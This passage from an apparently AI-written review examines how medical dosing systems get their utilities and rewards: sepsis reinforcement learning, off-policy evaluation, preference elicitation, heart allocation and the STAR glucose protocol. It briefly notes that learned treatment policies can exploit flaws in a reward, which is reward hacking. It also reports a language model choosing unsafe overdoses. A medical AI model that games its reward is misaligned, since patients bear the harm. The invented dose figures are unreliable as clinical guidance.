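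Jeter and colleagues also give a plausible explanation for such prediction errors. Vasopressors work almost at once, so within four hours a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give the drug and the pressure can recover. The four-hour summary may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a first compromise with the available data.

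Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe two further risks. The AI Clinician bases its recommendations only on the patient's current state, so it could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose that doctors would normally avoid. Because records omit fluid lost through the skin and breath, it could also recommend more fluid for a patient who is already visibly swollen with it.

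### Hand-set rewards: organ failure and lactate

Later systems give feedback during the stay as well as at the end. Most use the SOFA score, which adds up the severity of failure in six organ systems, and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, use this reward for each step in sepsis:

*a* × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0] + *b* × (change in SOFA) + *c* × tanh(change in lactate)

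Clinicians set the three weights, and a large reward for survival or penalty for death is added at the end. Because tanh levels off quickly, the penalty for a lactate rise of 2 is 96% of the penalty for a rise of 8 if lactate is in mmol/L, though the larger rise is far more alarming.

The SOFA terms can also favor a patient who gets much worse and then recovers over one whose condition stays the same. Suppose *a* and *b* are negative, so that both persistent and worsening organ failure lower the total. A patient whose SOFA score stays at 6 for two steps gets the penalty *a* twice, while a patient who goes from 6 to 12 and back to 6 never gets it, and the rise and fall cancel out. Unless later steps count for much less, the second patient gets the higher total, other things being equal. The final survival reward may keep a system from exploiting this, but clinicians who agreed to each term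 separately could easily have missed it.

Xu and colleagues' reward for ventilator settings has the same flaw as time in range. It gives full credit for blood oxygen between 94% and 98% and penalizes all values outside that range equally, so 93% scores the same as 60%.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for testing such systems, bases its sepsis reward on a smoothed SOFA score minus a penalty for vasopressor use. It leaves lactate out of the reward and monitors it separately as a safety measure. This prevents a system from trading a dangerous rise in lactate for a better SOFA score without anyone noticing, although someone still has to decide how much lactate is too much. The vasopressor penalty can represent side effects that SOFA misses, but it also builds in a preference for using less of the drug, and how much to use is one of the questions researchers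 hoped the data would answer.

### A utility learned from discharge summaries

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (April 2026), Tan, Chan and colleagues learn a utility from the summaries of patients' stays that doctors write at discharge. They criticise inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that clinicians acted almost optimally. Their method instead compares how the stays went, so it can in principle learn from bad decisions as well as good ones.

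They used 25,370 intensive care stays from a hospital in Boston. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid decline that doctors might have been able to change |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting problems |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
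| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The language model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Tan and colleagues then trained a neural network to assign a reward to every four-hour step, so that stays with higher scores would have higher total rewards. They used the same kind of preference formula as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues but gave more weight to pairs of stays with a large gap in scores and informative summaries. For example, a pair scored 5 and 2, with both summaries rated 0.9, gets a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, while a pair scored 5 and 4, with both rated 0.5, gets 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

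Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with them was 0.910, and their agreement with one another was 0.917. The next table shows how patients' total reward correlated with several outcomes under each of four rewards.

| Reward | Days alive without organ support | Death in hospital | Discharge score | Vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
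| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 | −0.30 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The learned reward tracks recovery better than the other rewards do, but it tracks death slightly less well. The reward with hand-set SOFA and lactate terms tracks recovery no better than the reward based on survival alone.

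Part of this agreement comes from how the scores were made. Patients who died get a score of 1 or 2 by definition. The language model was also told that going home generally reflects good recovery, so a correlation with the discharge score, which measures where patients went, is unsurprising. The correlation with days free of organ support is better evidence, though summaries usually mention organ support too.

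Tan and colleagues next trained a treatment policy on each reward and asked whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to the policy's. Each standard deviation of extra distance from the learned reward's policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week, the largest difference for any reward they tried. Distance from this policy was associated with death about as strongly as distance from policies trained on survival. The pattern was the same but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

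These results don't show that following the policy would help. Doctors give unusual or intensive treatment to patients who are getting worse, so distance from the policy may indicate a sicker patient. Tan and colleagues adjusted for age, illness at the start and several other factors, but not for what happened afterwards. Their finding that distance from the policy was associated with heavier drug use is even weaker evidence. If a policy recommends no vasopressor, a patient who received a large dose is further from it than one who received none, whether or not the dose was a mistake.

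The study also did not test whether the scores match what patients want. On the 150 summaries, the language model's readings were similar to clinicians'. But the researchers chose the ranking, which treats a possibly preventable death as worse than an expected one. The distinction matters for judging doctors, but many patients would see the two deaths as equally bad. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries and the language model may be biased, that requiring a summary favours well-documented stays, and that the system needs prospective testing.

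### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Xu and colleagues reported that medDreamer lowered mortality by 11.19% and 5.83% compared with clinicians, although no doctor had followed its advice. The figures come from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of past treatment to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy.

The simplest version, *importance sampling*, applies the propensity weighting described earlier to a whole policy. Suppose doctors gave an early vasopressor to 10 of 100 similar patients. Nine of those 10 survived, as did 63 of the other 90. To evaluate a policy of giving everyone the drug early, the method counts each of the 10 treated patients ten times and ignores the rest. Estimated survival is 90%, compared with the 72% recorded across all 100 patients. If one more of the 10 treated patients had died, the estimate would have been 80%.

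With a series of decisions, the weights multiply:

weight of a patient = product over steps of (probability of the given dose under the new policy / probability under the clinicians)

Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, multiplies each outcome by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of these weights. Patient records in their data averaged about 14 steps. If the new policy always gives one particular dose, only patients whose doctors gave that dose at every step have any weight.

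| Chance that doctors gave the advised dose at each step | Patients who match at all 14 steps, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4,877 |
| 80% | 440 |
| 50% | 0.6 |

A policy that differs from past practice half of the time has almost no patients to support an estimate of its results. The AI Clinician avoided very rare treatments, and in 513 of its 750 states it advised one that doctors had chosen more than 5% of the time. But a treatment that doctors chose 5% of the time multiplies a patient's weight in the estimate by 20, and two such treatments multiply it by 400.

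The estimated value of the AI Clinician's policy was 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues point out that a policy of never giving any drug also scored above the clinicians in most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues built. Komorowski and colleagues explain that the method evaluates this policy only on patients who received no drugs, and that these patients were the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

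That answers the objection that the policy comes out ahead by withholding treatment, but the patients whose doctors happened to agree with it may have been easier to save for some other reason. Both groups accept that the method provides little evidence about patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy, and those are the patients a new policy is supposed to help.

Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate patients under the clinicians' policy. It predicted 22.47% mortality, and the actual figure was 22.5%. Like other checks against records, this one covers only the treatments that doctors gave.

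Estimators can also give different results for the same policy. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models to choose sepsis treatments for 725 recorded stays, with and without access to a learned patient simulator. The *doubly robust* estimator in the table uses importance weights to correct a model's forecast.

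| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling | Unsafe overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 0.19% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.17 | 9.09 | 2.58% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 2.60% |

With access to the simulator, the language model scored worse than the clinicians on one estimate and achieved its best score on the other. Without the simulator, it beat the clinicians on both estimates but chose what Wu and colleagues class as an unsafe overdose almost 14 times as often. These overdoses may do less harm than the safety rule implies, but it seems more likely that the estimates miss the harm, because few recorded patients received such doses. In their survey *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) also question whether gains in retrospective tests reflect better decisions or imitation of flawed ones. *Indirect Influences* cautions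 that such tests may not capture a system's true clinical impact.

Even a perfect estimator would not show whether the utility is right. In the ward example, keeping the dose at 10 units produces lows on 1% of nights and highs on 60%, while raising it to 14 produces lows on 3% and highs on 20%. Even if these figures are exactly right, the evaluation favors undertreatment under the learned utility, which counts a low as 31 times as bad as a high and gives the smaller dose an expected utility of −0.91 and the larger one −1.13. With the doctors' own ratio of five, the values are −0.65 and −0.35, and the larger dose is better.

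Off-policy evaluation takes the utility as given and estimates how much of it a policy would achieve. Tan and colleagues chose not to compare their policies this way because each policy had its own reward, so the estimated values had no common scale. They instead compared recorded outcomes such as survival and days without organ support. This prevents a policy from appearing better just because its reward uses larger numbers, but someone still has to decide how many days on a ventilator are worth a small change in the risk of death.

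## Evidence from asking people: utilities built from stated preferences

A doctor's past doses reflect her forecasts, her habits and the staffing on her ward as well as her values. Researchers who want only the values can describe outcomes to people and ask which they prefer. Because the researcher gives the probabilities in the question, the answers don't depend on anyone's forecast. However, the wording of the question affects the answers, and people answer without having to live with the result.

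### Three ways to ask

The *standard gamble* comes directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The interviewer assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then offers a choice between an intermediate outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If the person has no preference when the gamble's probability of the best outcome is π, the utility of the intermediate outcome is π.

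Suppose a patient with diabetes chooses between a night when her glucose is certain to run above 180 mg/dL and a gamble between a night in range and a night with a fall below 54. She takes the high night when the gamble carries a 20% chance of the low, gambles at 2%, takes the high night at 10%, and can't decide at 5%. If a night in range has a utility of 1 and a night with a low has a utility of 0, her utility for a high night is 0.95. A low is 20 times as bad for her as a high, because compared with a night in range, a low loses 1 and a high loses 0.05.

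That ratio is very sensitive to her answer. It would be 50 if she were undecided at 2%, and 10 if she were undecided at 10%. The break-even ratio was about 9.7 in the earlier example of 100 patients on 15 or 20 units, so an answer of 10% favours 15 units and an answer of 11% favours 20, yet few people could reliably tell those two risks apart in an interview.

The *time trade-off* avoids probabilities by asking how much life a person would give up for better health. If she values 18 years without severe lows as much as 20 years with one every month, life with monthly lows has a utility of 18/20, or 0.9. The method suits lasting conditions better than the events of a single night. The answer also depends on how she values distant years. Someone who cares mainly about the next decade will give up later years more readily, which makes the lows look worse than she finds them.

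In a *pairwise comparison*, the patient says only which of two outcomes is better. Suppose one month has 2 low nights and 5 high ones, and another has 1 low night and 15 high ones. A patient who prefers the second month counts a low as more than ten times as bad as a high, assuming the harms of each night add up. Each question is easy to answer, but the answer gives only a bound on this ratio, so the interviewer has to ask many questions.

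Wording can change the answers to any of these questions. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation carried no immediate risk of death but gave poorer long-term survival. When the figures were given as chances of surviving, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures were given as chances of dying. The wording affected physicians as much as patients.

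Stated utilities also depend on the method used to elicit them. The standard gamble usually produces higher utilities than the time trade-off for the same condition, partly because many people are reluctant to gamble with their health. Designers can at least use more than one method and check whether the recommended dose changes.

### Prototype utilities for prenatal testing

A full set of standard gambles takes too long for routine care. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (first presented in 1998), Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) looked for a faster method. Their patients were pregnant women deciding whether to have Down's syndrome tests that can cause a miscarriage. Even a simplified model had 22 outcomes, which combined the tests, a miscarriage or termination, the child's health and the chance of a later pregnancy. Adding up separate scores for each feature wouldn't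 work, because a woman who has miscarried will usually want to be able to conceive again, but a woman with a healthy baby may not.

Chajewska and colleagues started from 55 women's complete utility functions, which another researcher had collected. On the scale, 0 was the woman's own death and 1 was a healthy baby after a pregnancy in which she knew throughout that the baby was unaffected. Researchers often use death as the zero point because they presume it is equally bad for everyone. That presumption, which nobody can check, lets them compare one person's numbers with another's.

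They then grouped women whose utilities led to similar advice and chose one woman's utility function as the prototype for each group. The measure of a bad match was

utility loss = expected utility of her own best strategy − expected utility of the prototype's best strategy

with both terms calculated from her own utilities. In the first insulin table, a prototype that values a high night at 0.8 leads to 15 units. A patient who values it at 0.95 would choose the same dose and loses nothing by the match. A patient who values it at 0.5 would do better on 20 units and loses 0.02. The method can therefore ignore large differences in values that don't change the decision.

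Only four of the model's 18 strategies were best for any of the 55 women. The program places a new patient using her answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether she prefers one outcome to another or to a gamble with a fixed probability. A teenager needed to answer at most six questions, and a 45-year-old at most five. The answers that mattered most for teenagers were about having no test and then having a child with Down's syndrome, while attitudes to abortion and miscarriage mattered more for 45-year-olds.

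When Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on women left out of the grouping, the utility loss shrank as the database grew. It stayed higher for 45-year-olds, probably because small differences in values change the best strategy more often at that age. With so few women in the database, a patient with unusual values may have no suitable prototype. The groups also depend on the forecast. If a new test halved the risk of miscarriage, women in the same group might need different advice. Researchers could then regroup the same 55 utility functions without interviewing anyone again, because the functions contain no probabilities of miscarriage or disease.

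### Asking what a heart-transplant policy should achieve

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) applied pairwise comparison to donor heart allocation, where a decision affects many patients at once, in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They object that earlier surveys asked about means instead of ends. For the US lung allocation rules, participants judged which patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, should matter more. Their answers mix values with guesses about how a rule would affect patients. Asking a diabetic patient to choose between 15 and 20 units of insulin has the same problem, because her answer depends on what she expects each dose to do.

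Zilberstein and colleagues instead showed people pairs of results that an allocation policy might produce. In one pair, the second option gained 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than the first and led to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it also led to 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could pick either option or say the two were too close to call.

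The fitted utility is a weighted sum of six results, with weights that add up to 1. Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it, and the program chooses the next pair so that the answer will split the remaining possibilities near the middle. If there were only two results, the first question might establish whether one should get more than half the weight, and the next whether it should get more than three quarters. After up to 30 such questions, a second stage takes a large set of candidate weightings, asks for more comparisons among a sample of them, and discards those that the answers rule out. The first stage is fast in practice, and the second guarantees the required precision if the answers are consistent.

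The researchers invited members of academic communities, and 26 people completed the survey, answering 40 questions on average. The table gives their weights.

| Result of the policy | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 | 0.09 |
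| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter distance from donor to recipient | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Participants disagreed more than the average weights show. For patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the average, so some participants must have cared far more about these patients than others did.

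Each participant then answered ten more questions, with pairs drawn at random, to test the fitted utility.

| Gap allowed before a prediction counts as wrong | All answers | Close calls left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the 93.6% is the share of clear answers in which the chosen option had the higher utility or fell short by no more than 0.1. That tolerance is generous. Two of the allocation policies compared in a later simulation differed by only 0.011 in average utility, so if the scales are comparable, the tolerance is about nine times that difference. The exact figure of 75.8% is a better guide to how well the utility predicts a choice. Some of the misses may come from people contradicting themselves, which the researchers could measure by repeating questions.

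Zilberstein and colleagues also checked whether a weighted sum was too simple. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in words, and language models used those explanations to predict their new answers. The best model got 79.2% right, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference is about four answers out of 130, and the language models may have been poor predictors, so this is weak evidence that people's values combine as a weighted sum. A weighted sum would be harder to defend for glucose, because one that counts nights with low glucose can't give the third such night in a week more weight than the first.

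In a simulation based on records from 2019, the current American policy for allocating hearts achieved 66% of the utility of an allocator with perfect foresight. A policy optimised for the survey's average weights achieved 95%. But a simple rule that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92% without using the weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from prioritising years of life gained. The survey's weights mainly helped disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 66.2% under the optimised policy and 60.8% under the simple rule.

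### Marking good stretches of a glucose record

When someone compares two ten-day glucose records, their single answer covers thousands of readings and doesn't show which hours mattered. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PAINT that collects more detail. Patients look at a graph of their own glucose and insulin and draw a line underneath it, high where things went as they wanted and low where they didn't. A neural network learns to predict the height of the line and then labels the rest of the patient's records.

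A second program learns a dosing policy from those labels. It starts from a safe policy, which the researchers trained to minimise Magni risk, and maximises

λ × (predicted total reward) − (chosen dose − safe dose)²

averaged over the situations in the records. The patient can adjust λ with a slider. At a low setting the doses stay close to the safe policy, and at a higher one they follow the patient's labels more. The learned utility therefore operates within limits that come from a specified one. The limit applies to doses rather than to their accumulated effects, a weakness that the earlier experiments on reward hacking exposed.

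Emerson and colleagues generated the labels from formulas instead of having patients draw the lines, and tested the method on three virtual patients: an adult, an adolescent and a child. They report a 15% reduction in risk compared with a standard automatic controller, whose glucose target they adjusted to suit each goal. The table gives total Magni risk, where lower is better.

| Goal of the labels | Standard controller | PAINT |
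|---|---|---|
| More time in range | 34,489 | 24,180 |
| Less time below range | 23,320 | 23,420 |
| Steadier glucose | 25,220 | 21,480 |

For the goal of fewer lows, where safety matters most, PAINT did slightly better on time below range but had no advantage in risk. Its largest gain was over a standard controller with a target of 100 mg/dL, close to the riskiest setting the comparison allowed. With no particular target, the same controller had a risk of 20,730, lower than PAINT's for any of the three goals. The 15% therefore measures how safely PAINT pursued a requested goal, and only in simulation. It doesn't show that acting on patients' preferences is safer than ordinary automatic control.

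PAINT still performed well when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels. Emerson and colleagues see this as good for safety, and it protects patients who label their records carelessly. It also suggests that the labels had limited influence, since a controller that followed them closely should have behaved differently. In another test, the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2% to 44.2%, but the controller gave the extra insulin after the meals instead. Emerson and colleagues suspect that doses before meals varied too little in the records for the program to learn a new approach. The result would satisfy a patient who wanted better glucose, but not one who wanted earlier insulin for some other reason.

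### Physicians' utilities in dose-finding trials

Early cancer trials traditionally choose a dose by its toxicity alone. Phase I–II trials also consider whether the drug works, so their designers must decide how much toxicity to accept for a better chance of response. *Utility based approach in individualized optimal dose selection using machine learning methods* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to do this, in which clinicians assign a utility to each combination of response and toxicity. Response without toxicity gets 1, toxicity without response gets 0, and the clinicians choose values in between for having both or neither.

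The probabilities and utilities in this table are invented.

| | Response only | Neither | Both | Toxicity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the lower dose | 36% | 54% | 4% | 6% |
| Probability at the higher dose | 39% | 26% | 21% | 14% |
| Utility with an aggressive tumour | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Utility with a slow-growing tumour | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

For a patient with an aggressive tumour, the lower dose has an expected utility of 0.36 + 0.54 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.604 and the higher dose has 0.641, so the higher dose is better. For a patient with a slow-growing tumour, the lower dose is better, with an expected utility of 0.70 compared with 0.63 for the higher dose. The two patients have the same forecasts and differ only in their utilities.

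Clinicians may refuse to use a very toxic dose however well it works. As one remedy, Li and colleagues triple the weight on toxicity once its probability reaches 30%. The higher dose in the table has a 35% chance of toxicity, so its score with an aggressive tumour falls from 0.641 to 0.361, and the lower dose then scores higher. Like a chance constraint, this penalty takes effect abruptly, so a forecast that is wrong by one percentage point near the limit can reverse the recommendation.

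Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023), in *Risk–benefit trade-offs and precision utilities in phase I-II clinical trials*, describe a design for sitravatinib, a kidney-cancer drug, with separate utilities for patients with a favourable, intermediate or poor prognosis. They asked specialists how many days without serious toxicity, out of 84, were worth half as much as all 84. The answers were 42 days for the intermediate group and 28 for the poor one. For the favourable group the article prints 79, but its formula corresponds to 70:

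toxicity utility = 140 × (days without toxicity / 84)^α

with α at 3.80, 1.00 and 0.63 for favourable, intermediate and poor prognosis. The tumour's response adds to this score. A partial response is worth 60, 90 or 120 points depending on the group, a complete response 140, and stable disease 20. If the cancer progresses, the toxicity score halves.

A partial response with serious toxicity on day 42 scores about 70 for patients with a favourable prognosis and about 210 for those with a poor one. Stable disease without toxicity scores 160 in every group, so the preferred outcome depends on prognosis. Msaouel and colleagues argue that people with aggressive disease will usually accept more toxicity for a chance of controlling it, while those who expect to live for years will accept less. But they note that in one type of advanced breast cancer, older patients are typically less willing to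 accept severe side effects for longer survival, so the pattern isn't universal.

Part of the difference between groups belongs in the forecast rather than the utility. In another of their examples, a higher dose halves the death rate in both groups. Median survival rises by 17.3 months in the favourable-prognosis group and by 2 months in the poor-prognosis group. But survival at three months rises by 5.5 percentage points in the favourable group and by 24.1 points in the poor one. A designer who scores three-month survival because it is quick to measure will see the larger benefit in the poor-prognosis group, even if everyone has the same values.

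The sitravatinib design also excludes a dose for a group when the data make it more than 85% probable that toxicity exceeds 40%, or that progression exceeds a limit set for that group. In simulations it compared well with a design that ignored prognosis and with separate trials for each group. The simulations can test whether the design finds the best dose under the specialists' utilities, but not whether the specialists judged their patients' wishes correctly. The design would apply the group's utility even to a patient with a poor prognosis who mainly wants to avoid side effects.

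### When clinicians prefer an answer that is no safer

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' overall preferences reflect their own judgements of safety. More than 700 clinicians compared pairs of answers that 13 language models gave to medical questions, without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the better answer in each pair and rated both from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria.

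In the 5,168 clinical comparisons with complete data, clinicians rated the preferred answer no safer than the other in 46.0% of cases (equally safe in 42.0% and less safe in 4.0%). In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety-related criterion. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But completeness partly reflects safety, since an answer that leaves out a warning is less complete and less safe.

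When clinicians gave two answers different safety ratings, they preferred the safer one 93% of the time (they preferred the safer answer in 54.0% of all comparisons and the less safe one in 4.0%). The same person gave the rating and the preference, so a good overall impression may have raised both and increased their agreement. The ties partly support Elhassan and colleagues, who call preference a poor proxy for safety, because a preference between two equally safe answers can't reflect a difference in safety.

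These results don't show that people who compare treatments would choose dangerous ones. The clinicians were judging text, and the safety scores are opinions about answers rather than patient outcomes. A utility learned from overall preferences could still fail for a related reason, because a program can learn how much a glucose low matters only from comparisons in which the option that avoids the low is worse in some other way. If the options in nearly every pair are equally safe, or the safer one is also better in other ways, the answers leave that trade-off uncertain. Researchers who ask people to compare glucose records should therefore include pairs in which the smoother-looking record contains a short, deep low at 3 a.m., and should ask about danger separately.

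Elhassan and colleagues correct their ranking of models by reversing any preference for an answer that the same clinician rated lower on harmlessness or accuracy. This is reasonable for written advice, where a safer answer usually has no downside for the reader. The same correction would be far too strict for treatments, because it would reverse every choice of a drug with more side effects, no matter how much longer the drug helped the patient live.

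### Whose preferences should count

Patients have the strongest claim to set the utilities, because they live with the result. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2021), in *Making Patient-Specific Treatment Decisions Using Prognostic Variables and Utilities of Clinical Outcomes*, argue that each patient's goals and values should guide her treatment and that utilities can make them explicit. The sitravatinib design nevertheless took its utilities from physicians, because a trial needs them before the first patient enrolls.

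A patient who has never had a seizure from low glucose may not know how bad one is, but a specialist who has seen many can describe it to her and let her judge. A doctor's own utility may include things that don't matter to the patient, such as the fear of blame for an overnight low, which is easier to trace to a dose than kidney damage ten years later.

The public has a claim to a say when treating one patient disadvantages another. Everyone waiting for a heart has a reason to favour rules that put them first, so the values behind the rules should come from a broader group. The same applies when public money pays for treatment. In England, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to fund generally uses values that researchers collected from the general public. But people who live with a condition often rate it as less bad than the public does, so public values can make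 a treatment look more worthwhile than its patients think it is. Averaging the public's answers can also neglect small groups. A sample of 26 volunteers from academic communities is a poor substitute for either the public or the people on the waiting list.

An unconscious patient cannot state her preferences, so doctors usually ask relatives what she would have wanted. Studies cited in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) found that when the medically right choice is unclear, relatives guess correctly only slightly more often than chance. David Wendler, Annette Rid and other colleagues had earlier proposed using an algorithm to predict the patient's wishes from the survey answers of people of similar age, gender and insurance status. Critics replied that even an accurate prediction could fail to respect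 the patient, because it would not be based on her own reasons. The same objection applies to utilities for prognostic groups.

Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and earlier answers to health questions. They argue that its predictions would reflect her values more directly, and that it would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than relatives. It could also predict how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have. The proposal was hypothetical at the time. In the heart-transplant survey, language models given a participant's own answers and explanations predicted new answers no better than a weighted sum did, which is some reason for caution.

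For an insulin dose that affects only one patient, her own values should take priority over those of doctors or the public whenever she can express them. If she can't, doctors can repeat the calculation with several plausible utilities, as Msaouel and colleagues suggest. In the first insulin table, 15 units is the better dose for anyone who values a high night above 0.6, so a doctor who is confident that the patient would have valued it above 0.6 doesn't need to know whether she would have said 0.8 or 0.95. In the example with 100 patients, 0.8 leads to 20 units and 0.95 to 15, so the doctor has to find out more about what she would have wanted or choose on her behalf.

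## Evidence from patients treated by such systems

Most of the dosing systems described so far have never treated a patient. A few have, and many people with diabetes now wear pumps that adjust insulin doses automatically. These systems mostly use glucose targets and safety limits instead of a full utility function. Their trials measure glucose, and few have been large or long enough to detect an effect on health. In two much larger trials, hospital staff or doctors adjusted treatment towards either a higher or a lower target, and in both trials more patients died under the lower one.

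### How STAR chooses a dose

Severe illness makes the body resist insulin, and the resistance can change within hours. STAR, the intensive-care protocol mentioned earlier for its 5% limit on lows, forecasts that change. In *Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control*, Evans, Shaw and colleagues (2011) describe the version they tried at Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand.

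After each glucose reading, the software fits equations for human metabolism to the patient's recent readings, insulin and feed. The fit gives the patient's current *insulin sensitivity*, a measure of how strongly insulin is lowering their glucose. The software then uses records from earlier patients to predict a likely range for sensitivity over the next one to three hours. For each available combination of insulin and feed, it uses the top and bottom of that range to calculate the 5th and 95th percentiles of glucose, respectively.

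In STAR's equations, insulin always lowers glucose, so STAR can't learn the reversed effect that the forecasters learned in the simulations. It can still make errors if a patient's condition changes faster than earlier patients' did, for example after a doctor stops a steroid.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) on 2 units of insulin an hour and 80% of the feeding goal. STAR can give up to 6 units an hour but can't add more than 3 at once, and it can change the feed by up to 20 percentage points. Its step sizes leave 90 combinations of insulin and feed. The nurse decides to take the next reading in two hours. STAR targets a 5th percentile of glucose of 79 mg/dL (4.4 mmol/L) for that interval. The table shows four of these combinations, with invented forecasts.

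| Insulin (units per hour) | Feed (% of goal) | 5th percentile (mg/dL) | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 95 | 119 | 142 |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 106 | 131 |
| 4 | 80 | 68 | 94 | 121 |
| 4 | 100 | 79 | 106 | 135 |

The limit rules out 4 units with 80% feed. Two combinations meet the limit exactly. STAR picks the one closer to the current treatment to reduce the nurse's work, so the patient gets 3 units and the same feed.

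STAR does not keep the present dose of 2 units, although it is safer, because the limit on lows also serves as the target. If the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, raising the dose from 2 to 3 units increases the risk of a reading below 79 by about 5 percentage points and cuts the chance of one above 117, the top of the target band, by about 31 points. The increase is worthwhile only if a reading below 79 is less than six or seven times as bad as one above 117. Like other methods that use chance constraints, STAR does not require anyone to state that ratio.

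Other rules guard against a wrong forecast. If a reading is more than 18 mg/dL below the forecast 5th percentile, STAR stops any background insulin infusion and requires another reading within an hour. When glucose is above 135 mg/dL, it aims to lower the median by only 15% in the next hour. Hospitals can also change the 5% limit. A Belgian pilot set it at 99 mg/dL (5.5 mmol/L), which puts more weight on avoiding low glucose within the same framework.

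### Glucose and deaths under STAR

The pilot covered seven patients and 660 hours. Median glucose was 106 mg/dL, and the lowest reading was 63. Evans and colleagues put the share of readings below 79 at 4.5% in their summary but 8.0% in their results table. Only the lower figure is within the 5% limit that applied to most of the nurses' choices.

*Safety, efficacy and clinical generalization of the STAR protocol* (Stewart, Pretty and colleagues, 2016) compared 267 Christchurch patients treated with STAR from 2011 to 2015 with 292 treated from 2005 to 2007 under SPRINT, the unit's earlier paper-based protocol. STAR aimed for blood glucose of 79–144 mg/dL, while SPRINT had aimed for 72–110 mg/dL.

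| | SPRINT | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 79 and 144 mg/dL (median episode) | 93.0% | 86.6% |
| Patients with a reading below 72 mg/dL | 62.0% | 26.3% |
| Patients with a reading below 40 mg/dL | 0.3% (1 patient) | 1.5% (4 patients) |
| Share of feeding goal delivered | 73% | 86% |
| Readings per day | 15.8 | 13.6 |
| Deaths in hospital | 26.0% | 30.0% |

Stewart and colleagues conclude that STAR outperformed SPRINT, mainly because patients got more food with less nursing work and equally safe control, but the results in their table are more mixed. Mild lows were much rarer with STAR, but SPRINT kept glucose within STAR's own target band for longer. The differences in deaths and severe lows could easily be due to chance, and the STAR patients were somewhat sicker on arrival. The comparison also leaves out 225 of the 625 STAR episodes because staff had used a different target. If doctors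 chose other targets for patients whose glucose was hard to control, the remaining episodes make STAR look better than it was.

STAR has since changed how it forecasts insulin sensitivity. The older risk model used only the current value. Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2019), in *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control*, added the previous value, so a patient who has been stable usually gets a narrower forecast. In records of 681 treatment episodes, about 90% of later sensitivities fell between the predicted 5th and 95th percentiles, as they should. The new ranges were narrower than the old ones about 70% of the time, so the old model had often been more cautious than necessary. The coverage check is a better test of calibration than most forecasters in earlier sections have passed, but it doesn't show that the range is right for each kind of patient.

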